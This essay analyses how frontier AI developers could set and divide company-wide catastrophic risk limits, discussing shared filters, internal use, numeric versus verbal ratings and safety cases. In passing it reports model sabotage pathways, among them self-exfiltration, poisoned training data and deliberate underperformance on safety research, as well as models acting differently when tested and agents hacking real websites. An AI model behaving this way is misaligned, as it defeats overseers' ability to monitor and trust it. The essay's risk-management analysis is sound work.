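SaferAI, which scored developers' safety frameworks, has also designed its own. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) begin with a company's risk tolerance. They prefer to state it as a limit on probability multiplied by severity, such as $5 million of expected damage a year. If severity is hard to quantify, the company can describe a harmful event in words and limit only its probability. One of their examples is a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

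Campos and colleagues recommend the second method only for the short term, but it seems better suited to catastrophes. A 1% chance of $500 million in damage and a one-in-a-million chance of $5 trillion in damage both have an expected damage of $5 million. A limit on expected damage would treat these risks alike, while a limit on the chance of a multi-trillion-dollar disaster would directly restrict the worse one.

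Engineers can't observe either kind of tolerance in a model, so the framework uses two kinds of measurable indicator. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, are proxies for the danger. Key control indicators, such as how many times a month users get past the safeguards, indicate how strong those safeguards are. Once the company sets its tolerance, each level of danger requires a minimum level of control.

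In the framework's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A company that can't reach that level must pause development until it can.

Analysts connect a test score to an amount of damage by breaking a scenario into steps and asking experts to estimate each one. The experts might decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. Those tasks become the test. SaferAI has since developed this into a six-step procedure, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies to cyberattacks.

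Campos and colleagues admit that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk within the tolerance, and developers have hardly tried to show it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 10% on the criterion of stating its risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities, and only because the company mentioned that it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks.

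### The limits for nuclear plants

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford-led review (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), reports that British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a principle common in safety regulation. A developer could usefully copy this middle band, because a single limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it has met it.

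The numbers are harder to copy. They concern the risk of a death, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. British regulators tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of a death, so a developer that adopted that limit would accept the same risk of a much worse event. The nuclear limits also apply to each plant, so they don't limit a company's total risk. Aviation regulators started from a total and divided it among about a hundred possible failures, and an AI developer would have to divide its own total among its models.

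### Ten releases under one limit

Suppose a developer's board accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, but managers apply that limit to each model separately. If customers use ten new models over the year, each at that limit, and the models fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. This is about ten times the risk the board accepted.

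Managers have to divide the limit among the releases, which leaves about 1 in 100,000 for each. They also have to count older models that are still in use. If customers keep using ten models from the previous year, managers have to divide the limit among twenty models, which leaves 1 in 200,000 for each.

Campos and colleagues call the tolerance a risk "budget" and suggest dividing it among capabilities. A company that concentrates on coding, for example, might give a larger share to cyberattacks. But the risk register they propose records only the riskiest model's level for each danger. If that level were 1 in 10,000 and the total across all models were ten times higher, directors who relied on the register would see only the lower figure. The register would also need to list the total for each danger.

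### When every release depends on the same safeguard

The ten releases probably don't fail independently, because a developer tends to protect its models in the same way. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures in the same release. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests has a 1 in 100 chance of failing badly during the year, and the filter that checks its answers has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the two failures are independent, each release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, and ten releases with ten separate filters together have a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

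If one filter protects all ten models, the yearly total barely changes, but a failure of the filter exposes every model at once. The chance that at least one of them then causes a catastrophe is almost 10%, compared with 1% when a filter protecting a single model fails.

A mistake about the shared filter also makes the estimate less accurate than a mistake about a separate one. If the shared filter is ten times as likely to fail as the company thinks, the total rises to about 1 in 1,000. The same mistake about one of ten separate filters wouldn't quite double the total, although the company would have ten chances to make it. No release team can fix a weak shared filter by making small improvements to its own model, so the company needs one person responsible for the filter and a second safeguard that doesn't fail for the same reasons.

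Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors' chats for eleven months, and the company published a risk rating during that time. An estimate that those filters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing would have been badly wrong for those chats, even if it was right for chats with the general public.

Different risk arguments can likewise rely on the same evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report examines eight ways a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe, including poisoned training data and a model that copies itself to an outside server. Its arguments about most of the eight rely on the same four supports: what Anthropic expected before training, its tests of the model's alignment, its safeguards, and its findings about what the model can't do. The report acknowledges that a substantial change to any one of these supports could increase the risk substantially. According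 to thezvi, the August report similarly concedes that many of its claims would fail if models turned out to be good at misbehaving covertly. Eight reassuring ratings are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be.

### A separate share for internal use

If the board allocates its whole risk limit to releases, any risk from the company's own use of its models will take the total over the limit. In its February report, Anthropic expects a "substantial fraction" of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from use inside the company. Models are likely to get many of their most powerful permissions there first, and sabotage there could most affect the future development of AI.

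Suppose the board reserves half the limit for internal use. Each of the ten releases then gets 1 in 200,000.

| How managers apply the limit of 1 in 10,000 | Each release | All ten releases | Internal use | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full to each release | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Not counted | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Divided among the releases | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Not counted | Above 1 in 10,000 |
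| Half for releases, half for internal use | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Dividing the internal share among activities, such as writing training data or changing security code, makes more sense than dividing it equally among models, because a model's risk grows with its permissions. If a company decides not to release a dangerous model but employees keep using it, the company still has to count that model's share as used.

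### The case against the numbers

All the results in the example follow from invented figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that most estimates of AI risk are in words, and that the numerical ones often come from consulting experts.

Waiting would not give companies enough data to measure catastrophic risk. A company would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that its yearly chance of one was no more than 1 in 10,000. Ten identical companies would each need about 3,000 years, and none would keep the same models for more than a few years.

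In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risk is the lack of a list of possible catastrophes, since nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios, including what might have prevented each disaster, and that a separate group estimate the likelihood and damage as an insurer would. Keeping the groups apart should make the estimators less attached to the scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues don't claim that this would remove the uncertainty.

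Expert estimates of the risk also differ too much to give a single figure. Insiders often state a "p(doom)", their guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, but disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

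Better tests might narrow these differences, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. This is worse than ordinary measurement error, which would make some models look too safe and others too dangerous. Models that behave better in tests would all look too safe, so adding up their results would not cancel the errors.

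Finally, a precise total could encourage a company to take more risk. If managers estimate the company's risk at 1 in 20,000, somebody may argue that half the budget remains, leaving room for another release. That room may not exist if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. AIG also had a precise figure, but the model that produced it left out the collateral terms.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can hide uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of harm. They also describe an established practice of accepting a higher risk in one area if the company has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. In AI, this could let a developer offset a greater danger from biological weapons with better protection against fraud. They find little research on whether the usual methods of adding up risks work for frontier AI, and no agreement on whether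 one unacceptable risk should make the total unacceptable.

### Ratings in words

These objections are strong, but a company that avoids numbers still accepts some risk when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't tell how much. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, so analysts learn less from it.

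Anthropic's ratings show why risk is hard to measure across a whole company. In February 2026, it rated the risk from sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from novel weapons as "low" with substantial uncertainty. A director can't add these ratings together to find out whether the company's total risk is low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, but those labels don't show whether the risk doubled or increased a hundredfold.

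Anthropic rates how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if the whole industry had models and practices like its own. A company-wide limit would restrict the chance that Anthropic itself causes a catastrophe, which neither rating quite measures. Comparisons with other models can also hide a slow increase in risk, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model carries 10% more risk than the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten increases the risk is about 2.6 times the original.

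No frontier developer appears to have published a yearly probability of catastrophe for its whole operation. The closest public figure from inside one comes from Paul Christiano, the OpenAI foundation director, who puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control in the next year at 4%. That is 400 times the limit in the ten-release example, but it is a subjective estimate that covers every developer. The Forecasting Research Institute's study gives figures for the world as a whole. Its experts attribute about two-thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if AI advances rapidly. A board could not work out its own company's share of the risk from either source.

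Companies do have usable numbers for smaller failures. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and three of these led to hacks of real websites. A board could limit the number of such incidents, the hours a filter is off, or the number of agents working without monitoring, and staff could check every week whether the company was within those limits. But Anthropic found these incidents only when it later searched its records, so a low count is reassuring only if the company is looking for incidents.

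### A written argument that outsiders can attack

A developer can publish a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, instead of a number. Anthropic tried this in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by two of its own researchers and another by METR.

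The February 2026 report uses the same method. One of its eight pathways is that a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research. Each act would be simple, such as writing buggy code, but the model would have to do it very often to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic relies mainly on its tests, which found no sign of goals that would lead the model to do this, and it rates that evidence as strong. It rates its monitoring as weak here, because a model might underperform without writing anything suspicious in its reasoning. It also thinks such behaviour would be unlikely to make a particular experiment take more than four times as long.

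A reader who distrusts the alignment tests can see that little else supports the conclusion, which a figure of 1 in 100,000 would not show. Critics can also get the argument changed. METR found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Because METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, it published an updated review along with the original and described the differences in an appendix.

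Written safety arguments can miss unforeseen dangers. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers designed safety cases for mature technical systems, and that these can't rule out unknown dangers. When risks are numerous and poorly understood, a safety case may create a false sense of safety. Thezvi makes a similar objection to Anthropic's eight pathways. Anthropic chose the pathways and prepared an answer to each, so its success with those eight is weak evidence that it could handle a danger it didn't foresee.

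The reviewers may not be independent either. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which developers chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

A board can use both methods. Some researchers propose that developers use a safety case to argue that the probability of catastrophe stays below a stated limit. The board could set that limit for the whole company and ask outside reviewers which assumptions support more than one part of the argument. In the ten-release example, the reviewers would find the shared filter before estimating any probabilities.
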